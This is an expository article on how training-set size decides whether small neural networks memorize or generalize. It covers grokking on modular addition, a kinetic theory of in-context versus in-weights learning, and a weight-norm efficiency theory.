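# How dataset size decides when neural networks move from memorizing to generalizing

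## The two solutions and how their learning times are measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the outputs match the correct answers on a set of examples, the training set. A good match on the training set is weak evidence by itself that the network will do well on new examples, so researchers also check it on examples not used in training, called validation, test or held-out examples.

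A network can get a perfect score on its training set in two ways. In the memorizing solution, the weights store each answer separately, and the network fails on new examples. In the generalizing solution, the weights implement a rule that produces the answers, so the network also gets new examples right.

Whether a network ends up memorizing its training data or learning a general rule depends heavily on the number of training examples, D. Memorizing requires storing an answer for each extra example, while a correct rule already covers it. Memorizing should therefore get harder as D grows while learning the rule should not, so above some dataset size the rule should have the advantage. Two theories derive such a size, one from how fast a network learns each solution and the other from how large its weights must be to hold each. Testing either theory requires a task on which the two solutions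 are easy to tell apart and a careful definition of "learned by time t".

### Modular addition

The standard task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For example, 60 + 70 gives 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, few enough to test a network on all of them. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 61 comes after 60. The network is usually a small, single-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

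The memorizing solution here is effectively a lookup table. At a training fraction of 30% (D divided by all possible examples), it has about 3,830 entries. It can only guess at the other 8,900 or so pairs, and a random guess is right about once in 113 tries. But because a + b equals b + a, a network that stores the answer to 60 + 70 may give the same answer to 70 + 60. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) counts this as one of at least two kinds of memorizing on the task. About 30% of the held-out pairs have their mirror image in a 30% training set, so storage alone could score near 30% on held-out pairs, and a modest test score is therefore not evidence that the network has learned a rule.

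The generalizing solution is known in unusual detail, because Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took a trained network apart and found it. The network turns each number into a rotation. For a chosen frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network holds as a sine and a cosine. The middle layers combine the values for a and b with the schoolbook identity

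cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for sines, which yields the angle for a + b. A full turn of the circle leads back to the start, so the "subtract 113" step comes for free. Finally, each candidate answer c gets a score built from cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 exactly when c is correct.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. With k = 1, the correct candidate scores 1 and a candidate that is off by one scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose cosines all peak together only at the right answer. If all five carry equal weight, the correct candidate scores 5 and its neighbour about −2. Performance fell to chance when the researchers deleted those five frequencies from the network's output, and improved slightly when they deleted everything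 else. This is strong evidence that the network uses the rotations to compute its answers. The same rotations work for all 12,769 pairs, however many of them were in the training set.

### The first grokking experiments

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) reported the phenomenon that made these small tasks popular. They trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in missing entries in operation tables. In the most dramatic run, the operation was division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy barely improved before 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. Generalization that arrives long after the network has fitted its training data is called grokking.

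The delay depended steeply on the amount of data. The team measured this on a table of permutations of five objects, which has 14,400 entries, using seven random seeds per dataset size. With training fractions around 25 to 30%, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40 to 50%. If that 1% means one percentage point of the full table, the median time was five to eight times longer at 25% than at 30%. The time to reach 99% training accuracy stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, hardly changing with dataset size and, if anything, shrinking with less data. So nearly all of the effect of dataset size was on the time to generalize. With more data, the two accuracy curves rose closer together and the delay faded.

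On some tables, the networks did not generalize within the step limit. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they failed even when trained on 95% of the entries. Power and colleagues allowed 100,000 steps in most experiments, 500,000 for the permutation curve and a million for the division run. The limit matters because the division run would have looked like plain overfitting if it had stopped at 100,000 steps.

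### Why the weights keep changing after the fit

The network keeps changing after training accuracy reaches 100% because training minimizes a loss, not the number of errors.

The network gives each candidate answer a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. This loss never reaches zero. With 113 candidates, a correct logit that is 10 above all the others gives a loss of about 0.005. At 20 above, the loss is more than 20,000 times smaller, though the answer is right in both cases. Training therefore keeps raising the correct logit relative to the others even after every training answer is correct, usually by making the weights larger.

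Weight decay pulls the other way. It is a steady pull of all weights towards zero, with a strength written λ. The weight norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights) measures how large the weights are overall, and Varma and colleagues write the quantity that training minimizes as

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × (weight norm)²

where α sets how much weight norm counts against fit. Most of the grokking experiments train with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the size of each weight's step to its recent gradients and applies the decay separately. On every update AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, with η the learning rate. At the common settings η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a weight that the loss did nothing to sustain would halve in about 700 updates.

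Training can settle only where the training loss's push toward larger logits balances weight decay's push toward smaller weights. A solution that produces the same logits with smaller weights has a lower total loss, so training can keep changing a network that already fits its data. Weight decay isn't the full explanation, since the million-step division run used plain Adam without it. However, Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking on modular addition without weight decay or another form of regularization.

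### First crossings of a threshold

To compare runs, researchers reduce each accuracy curve to a single time. So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, spell out the definition that most of this work uses implicitly. Fix a threshold τ, say 98%. The time in question is the first checkpoint t at which accuracy A reaches it:

T(τ) = min { t : A(t) ≥ τ }

Applying this to held-out accuracy gives the generalization time, T_gen. Applying it to training accuracy gives the memorization time, T_mem, provided that held-out accuracy is still low at that point; otherwise the network may have used the rule to fit part of the training data. When generalization comes after memorization, T_gen is also called T_grok, and the grokking delay is T_grok − T_mem.

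A run has a T_gen once it reaches 98%, even if it later falls back below that level. Every run by So and colleagues stops at 50,000 updates, and runs that haven't reached 98% by then get no T_gen and are left out of the average. Near the smallest dataset size that works, perhaps one seed in five succeeds, so the average describes only that minority.

The threshold varies between studies. Power and colleagues used 99% accuracy. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, counted the steps to 90% accuracy on training and validation data and used the counts to sort runs into four kinds: comprehension (prompt generalization), grokking, memorization, and confusion, where the network fails to learn even the training data. When Nanda and colleagues varied the training fraction, they waited for the loss to drop below one millionth, which happens only some time after all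 the network's answers are correct. They note that other thresholds gave qualitatively similar plots. The choice hardly matters when accuracy rises sharply from chance to 100%.

When test accuracy rises in stages, T_gen depends on the threshold. Varma and colleagues show one such run, which they picked by hand for its odd shape. The network was trained on modular addition with D = 1,532, or 12% of the table. Test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then went to 100%. T_gen is therefore 8 million epochs with a threshold of 50% and 18 million with a threshold of 90%. If training had stopped at 10 million epochs, the run would not have counted as generalizing under the 90% threshold.

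Accuracy on held-out data also lags behind what the network has learned. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, with a training fraction of 30%, the network had finished memorizing by about 1,400 epochs, and test accuracy rose sharply at around 10,000. The rotations grew for most of the time in between, but their effect didn't show in test accuracy because the memorized answers were still adding noise to the logits for new pairs. T_gen therefore marks when the rule comes to dominate the output, which is well after the network starts to learn it.

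### Updates and epochs

An update is one change to the weights, and an epoch is one pass through the training set. Nanda et al. and Varma et al. compute every update from the whole training set, so in their papers one epoch is one update. With a fixed batch of B examples per update, an epoch over D examples takes D/B updates, so doubling the dataset doubles the number of updates per epoch.

Whether learning time is counted in updates or epochs can reverse a trend. In one experiment, So and colleagues trained transformers to produce score tables for aligning two short sequences of letters, with 160 examples per update. An epoch takes about 63 updates for a dataset of 10,000 examples and 625 for one of 100,000, so their limit of 50,000 updates allows 800 passes through the smaller set and 80 through the larger. Generalization took the fewest updates at an intermediate dataset size, but in the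 same runs it took fewer epochs as the dataset grew. Both descriptions are correct, since the number of updates more closely reflects the amount of computation, while the number of epochs is how often the network sees each example.

The curve reported by Power and colleagues is steep whether learning time is measured in updates or epochs. They used batches of at most 512 examples, so a smaller training set meant fewer updates per epoch. The slowdown from training on 25% of the data instead of 30% would therefore be about 1.2 times larger in epochs than in updates.

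Results from different teams may disagree even on the same task. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and found that 2,000 examples were enough for delayed generalization. At the smallest size that worked, test accuracy reached 100% after about 3,500 steps. Nanda and colleagues saw no generalization from about 2,550 examples in 40,000 epochs. Both used the same task and weight decay setting, so something else in the training set-up must account for the gap, and neither figure is a property of modular addition alone.

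### Two crossovers, and two ways to win

In this research, "crossover" can refer to two events. The first occurs within a single run at a fixed dataset size D, when a network that has memorized its training data later generalizes. One long run is enough to find it. The second occurs across dataset sizes, when training at small D leads to a different outcome than training at large D, so finding it requires a sweep of runs at different values of D.

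Nanda and colleagues varied the fraction of data used for training and found two boundaries, which separate three regimes. Networks trained on 10 or 20% of the data did not generalize within 40,000 epochs, those trained on 30 to 50% grokked, and those trained on 60% or more generalized with almost no delay. Zhu and colleagues propose the same sequence as a general hypothesis and call the regimes data insufficiency, sufficiency and surplus.

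There are two boundaries because the solution a network learns first may not be the one that training settles on if it runs long enough. In grokking, the network learns the memorizing solution first and settles on the generalizing solution later.

Varma and colleagues separated learning speed from weight size in a small simulation. They hard-coded two lookup tables, one correct everywhere and the other correct on the training data but confidently wrong on the test data, and let gradient descent learn only how strongly to use each. They could then set by hand how fast each table was learned and how large its weights had to be. When the correct table was slower to learn but needed smaller weights, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When it was slower and needed larger weights, test loss never fell. When it needed smaller weights and both tables were equally fast, test loss fell together with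 training loss. The simulation shows that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking, but the researchers do not present it as a model of the timing in real networks.

The upper boundary, between delayed and immediate generalization, thus depends on which solution the network learns first, which the theory based on learning speeds addresses. The lower boundary should depend on which solution training settles on, which the theory based on weight norm addresses. But an experiment can reveal the lower boundary only if it runs long enough. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 20% of the table and stopped after 40,000 epochs, when it had only memorized. Varma and colleagues used nearly the same network and settings with just 12% of the table, and their hand-picked run generalized fully after 18 million epochs.

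## Theory of a race between two learning speeds

The kinetic model places the crossover at the dataset size where memorizing the training data takes as long as learning the rule. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Nguyen and Reddy wrote equations for both processes and used them to predict how the crossover moves when the task changes.

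The theory comes from a study of in-context learning rather than modular addition. A transformer learns in context when it answers from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. It learns in weights when it answers from associations it stored during training. In the study's task, in-context learning is the generalizing solution and in-weights learning is the memorizing one.

### The task and the network

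Before training, Nguyen and Reddy generated K item-label pairs. Each item is a list of 63 random numbers, and its label is +1 or −1, chosen at random with equal probability. No rule connects items to labels, so nobody could work out a new item's label from the item alone.

Each training sequence contained N pairs picked at random from the K pairs (N was usually 100), followed by one of the N items again with its label blank. The network had to supply the missing label. It can find the matching item in the context and copy its label, or it can ignore the context and recall the label from memory. Recall requires one stored label per pair, while the copying procedure is the same for a thousand pairs or a million and also works on items that were not in the training data. K therefore has the same role as D, the number of training examples, in modular addition.

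The researchers used two tests to distinguish the solutions, and guessing scores 50% on both. The test for in-context learning used sequences of new items with new labels, so memorized training pairs were no help. The test for in-weights learning used the training pairs but left the target's copy out of the context, so the network had to rely on memory.

The network is a one-layer transformer. An attention head compares the target with every item in the context and averages information from the items, giving closer matches more weight. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), made of three plain layers with 512 units in each hidden layer, then turns the target and the head's output into an answer. Training used ordinary gradient descent with 128 sequences per update and a learning rate of 0.01. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was set to 10⁻¹⁰. This would shrink a weight by less than one part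 in a million over 450,000 updates, so it can't have decided the outcome.

With far fewer than about 10,000 pairs, the networks memorized the labels and never learned to copy, but with far more they learned to copy and did not memorize. The change between the two outcomes was sharp. Copying also appeared suddenly within a run, with in-context accuracy staying near 50% for a long time and then jumping to almost 100%.

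### A simplified model with two independent parts

The full transformer is hard to analyse because the head's output passes through the MLP, where it mixes with the target item. Nguyen and Reddy replaced it with a minimal model based on two assumptions.

They assumed, first of all, that the two parts work independently. The MLP sees only the target item and produces a logit z_MLP from memory. The head produces a logit z_ATT from the context. The model adds the two:

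probability of label +1 = σ(z_MLP + z_ATT)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If both logits are zero, the probability is one half.

They also assumed that two numbers capture everything important about the head. The number β sets how sharply the head focuses on the item that matches the target, and w sets how much the label it reads there counts towards the answer. Long lists of random numbers barely resemble one another, so the matching item stands out, and its share of the head's attention is

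e^β / (e^β + N − 1)

With 100 items in the context, the matching item gets 1% of the attention when β = 0, 60% when β = 5 and 99.6% when β = 10. The head averages the context labels, weighted by attention, and multiplies the result by w. The network therefore copies reliably only when β and w are both large, and both start near zero.

Nguyen and Reddy justify this model by its behaviour. When they trained it, it showed the same sharp change at a certain K and the same sudden arrival of copying as the transformer. They stress that they did not derive it from the transformer. They use it mainly to generate predictions that they could then check on the full transformer.

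### How memorizing slows copying

Close to the start of training, the model's average loss is approximately

loss ≈ (loss of the MLP alone) − (c₁/N) × (e^β w − c₂w²/2)

The quantity c₁ is the probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label, averaged over the K training pairs. It starts at 1/2, when the MLP is guessing, and falls towards 0 as the MLP memorizes. In effect, it measures how much of the task the MLP has not yet solved by memorizing. The other quantity, c₂, rises from 1/2 to 1 and matters much less.

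The MLP's own loss contains neither β nor w, and the second term is small at this stage. The MLP therefore memorizes as if the head were not there. The head does depend on the MLP, through c₁ and c₂. Gradient descent changes its two numbers at the rates

dw/dt = (c₁/N) × (e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) × w e^β

The factor 1/N appears because the head at first spreads its attention over all N items, so the one useful label is only a small part of its output. The factor c₁ appears because a network learns from its remaining errors. If the MLP already gives the right label 99% probability, little error remains, and the head's weights hardly change. The two parts add their logits and share no weights, but they still compete because the head can't learn from errors the MLP has already removed.

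The equations also explain the sudden jump. A larger w makes β grow faster, and a larger β makes both grow faster. Since β enters through an exponential, progress is slow for a long time and then very fast.

This growth starts because the target is one of the items in the context, so its label is more likely to be the one that is more common there. If 55 of the 100 context labels are +1, the target's label has a 55% chance of being +1. Averaging all the labels is therefore slightly better than guessing, even before the head can find the match. This advantage pushes w above zero, and once w is positive, focusing on the matching item improves the head's predictions.

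### How long copying takes to learn

While w is small, the term c₂w hardly matters and can be dropped. Dividing the equation for w by the one for β then gives dw/dβ = 1/w. If w starts at zero and β at β₀, the solution is

w = √(2(β − β₀))

Putting this back into the equation for β leaves one equation with one unknown:

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) × √(2(β − β₀)) × e^β

Because of the exponential, β would run off to infinity in a finite time. Nguyen and Reddy take that moment as the arrival of in-context learning. Integrating both sides up to that point gives

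2 ∫ c₁ dt = N√(2π) e^(−β₀)

Suppose that K is infinite, so that the MLP meets new pairs all the time and can't memorize. Then c₁ stays at 1/2, and the left side is simply the time that has passed. This gives the time the head needs when memorization does not interfere:

t_ICL ≈ N√(2π) e^(−β₀)

For N = 100 and β₀ = 0, t_ICL is about 250, in units proportional to training updates. The theory doesn't fix the conversion factor. Doubling N doubles t_ICL, but t_ICL depends exponentially on the starting value β₀, so a network that starts at −0.5 needs about 2.7 times as long as one that starts at +0.5. The formula holds for β₀ near zero. If β₀ is strongly negative, t_ICL grows faster, as N e^(−2β₀).

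### The kinetic threshold

With a finite K, the MLP memorizes, and c₁ shrinks during training. Nguyen and Reddy write the left side of the integrated equation as I_K(t) = 2∫c₁ dt. This integral grows at its full rate while the MLP is guessing and more slowly as the MLP learns. When the MLP gives the wrong label an average probability of 10%, the integral grows at a fifth of its original rate.

The head learns to copy when this clock reaches t_ICL. If the MLP memorizes quickly enough, the clock stops before it gets there, at a final value I_K(∞). A network therefore learns in context only if

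t_ICL < I_K(∞)

Nguyen and Reddy interpret I_K(∞) as the time the MLP takes to memorize K pairs. It adds up the remaining error over the whole of training, so it involves no accuracy threshold, unlike T_mem in the experiments on modular addition.

Finding the crossover requires knowing how I_K(∞) depends on K, and no existing theory supplied that. The researchers measured it instead. They trained the MLP by itself on between 500 and 50,000 pairs, with the same settings as before, and recorded c₁ throughout. The memorization time grew as a power of K:

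I_K(∞) ∝ K^0.7

Ten times as many pairs therefore take about 5 times as long to memorize, so each pair needs about half as many presentations. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) also finds that examples with random labels need fewer presentations each as the dataset grows, but there the number eventually levels off. If it also levels off for the MLP, the exponent would rise towards 1 at larger K, and 0.7 would hold only over a limited range.

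The kinetic threshold K* is the number of pairs at which the two times are equal. Setting t_ICL equal to I_K(∞) and solving for K gives

K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) × e^(−β₀/0.7)

In the standard setting, the context has N = 100 items and the threshold K* is about 10,000 pairs. Doubling the context to 200 items doubles t_ICL, so memorization must also take twice as long at the new threshold. Because memorization time grows as the number of pairs to the power 0.7, the threshold rises by a factor of 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7, to roughly 27,000 pairs. Longer contexts therefore favour memorizing. The formula predicts how the threshold changes but not the value of 10,000 itself, because its constant factor is unknown.

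### Running out of time or running out of room

A more familiar explanation of the threshold is limited capacity. As K grows, the MLP eventually can't store all the labels, and only copying can reduce the loss further. The same inequality covers this case. If some pairs are never learned, c₁ never falls to zero, so the head keeps learning until it can copy. Nguyen and Reddy call such a network capacity-constrained. In the kinetic case, the network could store all the pairs but learns to copy before it has memorized them all.

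Their network is an example of the kinetic case. The MLP by itself memorized up to 10,000 pairs almost perfectly, and its error fell fast enough for I_K(∞) to be finite even at 50,000 pairs, well above the threshold.

A rough calculation also suggests that the MLP has room to memorize more than 10,000 labels. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, estimated that transformers store about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter when they memorize random sequences. Each label is one bit, and an MLP of this size has roughly 300,000 parameters or more, so at that rate it could store at least 150,000 labels. The estimate comes from a different kind of network, but it would have to be too high by a factor of 15 for the MLP to run out of room at 10,000 labels.

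The two explanations also predict different effects of increasing the context length N. If learning speed sets the threshold, it should rise, because copying takes longer to learn in a longer context. The threshold should stay the same if storage sets it, because the MLP has nothing more to store.

Even a network with enough capacity to memorize every pair may not do so, because some pairs may be so rare that the network hardly ever sees them. If the frequency of a pair falls with its rank r as 1/r or more slowly, these rare pairs dominate the loss, and c₁ does not vanish. Nguyen and Reddy use this to explain an earlier finding that such uneven data encourage in-context learning.

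In a larger network, learning speed and storage capacity can set limits at different values of K. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from K random processes. Above about 94 processes, it generalized before it memorized. They estimate that above about 7,000 it would never memorize, however long the training, because it could no longer store and retrieve the processes. When they slowed only the learning of the generalizing circuit, without changing the architecture or storage capacity, the lower threshold roughly doubled, which is direct evidence that learning speed sets that threshold.

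### Tests on the full transformer

Nguyen and Reddy tested their predictions on the original transformer, in which nothing forces the head and the MLP to work independently.

The most demanding test was of how K* depends on context length N. The measured memorization exponent of 0.7 implies that K* should grow as N to the power 1/0.7, or 1.43. The team trained transformers over a range of N and K, located the threshold for each N by fitting an S-shaped curve to in-context accuracy, and found an exponent of 1.41. The agreement is impressive because the 0.7 was measured in MLPs trained without any context, and the 1.41 in complete transformers. Such a close match is partly luck, since a memorization exponent of 0.65 or 0.75 would have given predictions of 1.54 or 1.33. But the result clearly favours the kinetic explanation over a fixed storage limit, which doesn't explain why K* would change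 with N.

Testing the formula for t_ICL required removing memorization from the race, so the experiments used a new set of pairs at every update and measured the time until in-context accuracy passed 95%. Across roughly 100 random seeds for each context length, the median time grew in proportion to N, as predicted. The same held for a two-layer transformer. A few seeds took far longer than the rest. In the theory, this is due to β₀, because ordinary random variation in the starting weights appears in an exponent and so produces very uneven learning times.

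Because β₀ varies between seeds, each seed in effect has its own threshold, and networks near the threshold should also split into two groups. Two networks that start at β₀ = −0.1 and β₀ = +0.1 have thresholds about 33% apart, so for a K in between, one learns to copy and the other does not. Few runs should learn to copy late, because only seeds very close to their own threshold would have long delays. Suppose, for illustration, that the MLP's error decays exponentially. If the memorization time I_K(∞) is twice t_ICL, the head learns to copy after about 1.4 times t_ICL. If it is only 10% longer than t_ICL, the head takes 2.6 times t_ICL, and if it is 1% longer, 4.7 times. If the two times are equal, the head never learns to copy. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 seeds with K = 9,666 for up to 450,000 updates. As predicted, most networks either learned to copy fairly early or did not learn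 it at all.

The long tail and the two groups are weaker evidence than the exponent, because similar patterns could arise under any theory in which copying appears suddenly, at a time that depends on the random start.

The last of these tests concerned the imbalance between labels that first moves w away from zero. If every context contains exactly 50 labels of each kind, the average of the labels carries no information, and the approximate loss contains w(e^β − 1) in place of w e^β. At w = 0 and β = 0, the gradient is then zero for both w and β. Depending on small differences at the start, the network may move towards copying or towards a poorer solution with β below zero.

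The researchers trained networks from about 20 seeds for each K on these balanced sequences and counted a run as successful if its final in-context accuracy was above 75%. Far fewer runs succeeded than with ordinary sequences, and the threshold was much higher. Even with K = 31,336, about three times the usual threshold, many runs never learned to copy, and some got stuck at middling accuracy. The head's equations predicted this failure. A storage limit doesn't explain it, because balancing the labels within each context doesn't change how many labels the MLP has to store.

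### Why in-context learning can fade

Above K*, the race may have a second stage, in which a network that has learned to copy later loses that ability and answers from memory. This reverses the order of events in grokking. Nguyen and Reddy reproduced this loss of copying in their transformer, but only when they penalized large weights more heavily in the attention head than in the MLP.

Once the head copies reliably, its share of attention on the matching item is close to 1, and the loss simplifies to

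loss ≈ c₃e^(−w) + λ_w w²/2

Here λ_w is the strength of the penalty on w, and c₃ is the average of e^(−φ) over the training pairs, where φ is the MLP's logit in favour of the correct label. This average is about 1 before the MLP has learned anything and shrinks as the MLP memorizes.

Copying slows memorization without stopping it, by leaving the MLP with very little error to learn from. A head with w = 5 multiplies the MLP's loss, and with it the rate of memorizing, by e^(−5), or less than 1%. Memorization also continues in studies of in-context learning on other tasks. For example, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds that transformers trained on linear regression keep moving closer to the memorizing solution even when they have enough tasks to generalize.

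Without a penalty, w would keep growing slowly, and the network would go on copying. With one, w settles where the benefit of a larger value equals its cost:

w e^w = c₃/λ_w

With λ_w = 0.001, the penalty strength in the researchers' simulation of fading, w settles near 5.2 at first, when c₃ is about 1. It falls to about 1.7 once memorization has reduced c₃ to 0.01. At c₃ = 0.0001, w is below 0.1 and the head contributes almost nothing. The MLP can reduce c₃ that far, since c₃ fell below 10⁻⁵ when the researchers trained the MLP alone. The head thus fades because its weight is penalized and the MLP can now fit the training data without it.

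In further runs, a stronger penalty on the attention layer made copying fade sooner, and too strong a penalty kept the network from learning to copy at all.

The model also predicts how the losses on the two tests should be related during this stage. When the network copies well, its loss on the in-context test is about e^(−w). On the in-weights test the target's match is missing, so the head settles on some other item. That item has the wrong label half the time, at a cost of about w, for an average loss of w/2. Eliminating w gives

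in-weights loss ≈ −½ log(in-context loss)

An in-context loss of 0.01 should therefore come with an in-weights loss of about 2.3. After copying has faded, the same relation holds with the two losses swapped, because the MLP is confident about every item and wrong about half of the new ones. The measured losses followed these curves closely. The relation follows from the assumption that the two logits simply add, so this is a fairly direct check on that assumption.

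Independence may not hold in other networks. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied how in-context learning fades in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP, trained on images of handwritten characters. The in-context solution and the one that replaced it used the same second-layer heads. The two solutions competed but also helped each other, as networks struggled to learn in context when the data ruled out the other solution. In-context learning stopped fading when the context contained exactly the same image as the target, rather than another drawing of the same character. The match is always exact in Nguyen and Reddy's task, which is consistent with their needing an extra penalty on the head to make copying fade. But Singh and colleagues mention no weight decay in their training set-up,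 so a penalty on the head may not be the cause of fading in general.

### Limits of the theory

Nguyen and Reddy do not derive the measured exponent of 0.7, so it would have to be measured again for a different MLP, optimizer or kind of data. The exponent may be below 1 because networks get better at memorizing as they memorize more. Nguyen and colleagues observed this in transformers, which memorized a new set of random sequences faster after memorizing another. However, they attribute much of the effect to attention heads, which the MLP in the earlier experiment did not have, and they too leave deriving their exponent to future work.

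The derivation also assumes many more pairs than context items, many context items, and items long enough that unrelated ones don't resemble each other. When each item is a list of 63 numbers, two unrelated items still overlap by about 0.13, where a perfect match scores 1. In a very long context, some wrong item could resemble the target closely enough for the head to attend to it by mistake. Nguyen and Reddy expect the theory to fail in very long contexts but do not say at what length.

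Nearly all the tests used one small architecture and one synthetic task, and the task makes the two solutions unusually distinct. Because the labels are random, there are no partial rules to learn, and the head can learn to copy equally well from any set of pairs. In the operation tables of Power and colleagues, more data made the rule much faster to learn and hardly affected memorizing. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, by contrast, more pairs slow down memorizing, and the time to learn copying stays the same unless memorization interferes. Both patterns produce a crossover, but the power law for K* depends on the second.

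The kinetic model as it stands also does not explain grokking. In the model, a network that finishes memorizing before it learns to copy has no error left to learn from, so it never generalizes. But the networks trained on modular addition often generalized thousands of updates after memorizing. The equations suggest that weight decay on the MLP could make this possible. It would keep the MLP's logits from growing without limit, so c₁ would settle above zero and the head would keep learning slowly, provided the decay did not also hold back the head. Nguyen and Reddy did not analyse that case, and their training runs had almost no weight decay on the MLP.

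## Theory of which solution needs less weight norm

The kinetic model can't explain why a network that has already memorized its training data would later generalize. Varma and colleagues propose an efficiency model, in which the outcome depends on how much weight norm the memorizing and generalizing solutions each need. Because weight decay penalizes large weights, training should eventually settle on the solution that needs less norm. The critical dataset size, D_crit, is the size at which both solutions need the same norm.

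### What efficiency means

A solution is efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. The ratio of logit to norm is an imperfect measure of efficiency because it changes when the same solution is scaled up. In a simple κ-layer network with ReLU activations and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by c^κ. Doubling the weights of a three-layer network therefore makes the logits eight times larger and the ratio four times larger, without changing how the network computes its answers.

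Varma and colleagues therefore compare solutions at the same logit size. They write P for the weight norm a solution needs to produce logits of a fixed size, so a lower P means a more efficient solution. P_M is this norm for the memorizing solution, and P_G is the norm for the generalizing one.

In this theory, grokking requires that the task have both a memorizing and a generalizing solution, that the generalizing one be more efficient, meaning it produces equally large logits with less weight norm, and that the network learn it more slowly. The network therefore memorizes first. Weight decay keeps the logits from growing without limit, so the training loss settles slightly above zero. The gradient of the remaining loss still strengthens any part of the network that raises the correct logits, and the generalizing solution grows because it raises them with less weight norm. As it grows, the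 gradient strengthens the memorizing solution less, and weight decay shrinks that solution.

### The simulation with two lookup tables

In the simulation by Varma and colleagues, each of the two hard-coded lookup tables adds 1 to the logit of the answer it stores. The simulation multiplies each table's output by its own strength, w_G for the generalizing table and w_M for the memorizing one.

The researchers controlled learning speed by making each table's strength a product of two numbers, w = w₁w₂. The gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂, so a small w₂ slows learning. Both tables started with w₁ = 0, but w₂ started at 1 for the memorizing table and at 0.005 for the generalizing one. The initial growth rate of w is proportional to the square of w₂, so the generalizing table's strength grew 40,000 times more slowly at first.

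They controlled efficiency by assigning each table a weight norm of

norm = w^(1/κ) × P

This follows from the scaling rule above, since making the logits w times larger requires weights w^(1/κ) times larger. In the main run, κ was 1.2, P_G was 1 and P_M was 2.

With these values, the generalizing table stayed negligible until about step 2,500 and then replaced the memorizing table, while the total norm fell. Raising P_G from 1 to 4 kept the generalizing table from growing, and starting w₂ at 1 for both tables removed the delay. But the researchers chose the values of P by hand, so the simulation doesn't explain why a rule would be more efficient in a real network.

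### Why more data should favour the rule

Varma and colleagues reach that explanation by comparing a network trained on D examples with one trained on the same examples plus one more. They argue that the extra example can't make the network more efficient. If the second network produced the same logits with a smaller norm, it would also have been the better solution for the original D examples, and training on those should have found it already.

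A network that already gets a new example right doesn't have to change, so the generalizing solution needs the same norm at any dataset size. A memorizing network gets nearly every new example wrong and needs extra norm to store each answer. P_M should therefore rise with D while P_G stays constant.

The argument assumes that training finds the most efficient solution, which is doubtful. Varma and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between random seeds, and they suggest that some sets of rotation frequencies are more efficient than others. Training on a larger dataset might also find a more efficient solution than it found on a smaller one. The argument is therefore about averages, and D_crit may differ between runs.

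On modular addition, a memorizing network may also get mirrored pairs right for free, which slows the growth of P_M but doesn't stop it.

A rising P_M and a constant P_G still don't guarantee a crossover, because P_M must also start below P_G. Varma and colleagues rely on intuition for this condition. They write that memorizing is extremely easy with fewer than about five examples, so they hypothesize that it needs less weight norm than the rule does. This is plausible for modular addition, where a network can fit a single example by giving the same answer to every input, while the rule needs sines, cosines and a way to combine them. Their efficiency measurements also include some memorizing networks that needed less weight norm than generalizing ones. But for a very simple rule, memorizing might never need less weight norm, and then there would be no D_crit.

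If a task has few possible inputs, memorizing all of them could still take less weight norm than the rule, so no dataset would be large enough to favor the rule. This could explain why Power and colleagues saw no generalization on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 when training on 95% of the table, although their step limit is another possible reason.

The argument also gives no formula for D_crit, because that would require knowing how fast P_M grows and how large P_G is.

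### A worked example

The formula for the norm shows how the two solutions might share the work. With κ = 1, the penalty on the two tables is

(α/2) × (w_G² P_G² + w_M² P_M²)

Both tables raise the correct training logits equally, so the fit depends only on the sum w_G + w_M. The best split is the one with the smallest penalty for a given sum, which requires

w_G P_G² = w_M P_M²

The strengths therefore divide in proportion to 1/P². Suppose that each stored example adds the same amount to the squared norm, so that P_M² grows in proportion to D. P_M² equals P_G² at D_crit, so the generalizing table's share of the total strength is

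share = D / (D + D_crit)

This gives 20% at a quarter of D_crit, 50% at D_crit and 80% at four times D_crit. The example is only illustrative, since neither κ = 1 nor the proportional growth of P_M² was measured.

The share changes gradually, but test accuracy jumps at D_crit. On every test example, the correct answer gets a logit of w_G and one wrong answer gets w_M, so the simulated network gets every test example wrong when the dataset is smaller than D_crit and every one right when it is larger. Accuracy could fall in between only if the relative strength of the two solutions varied between inputs, as it may well do in a real network.

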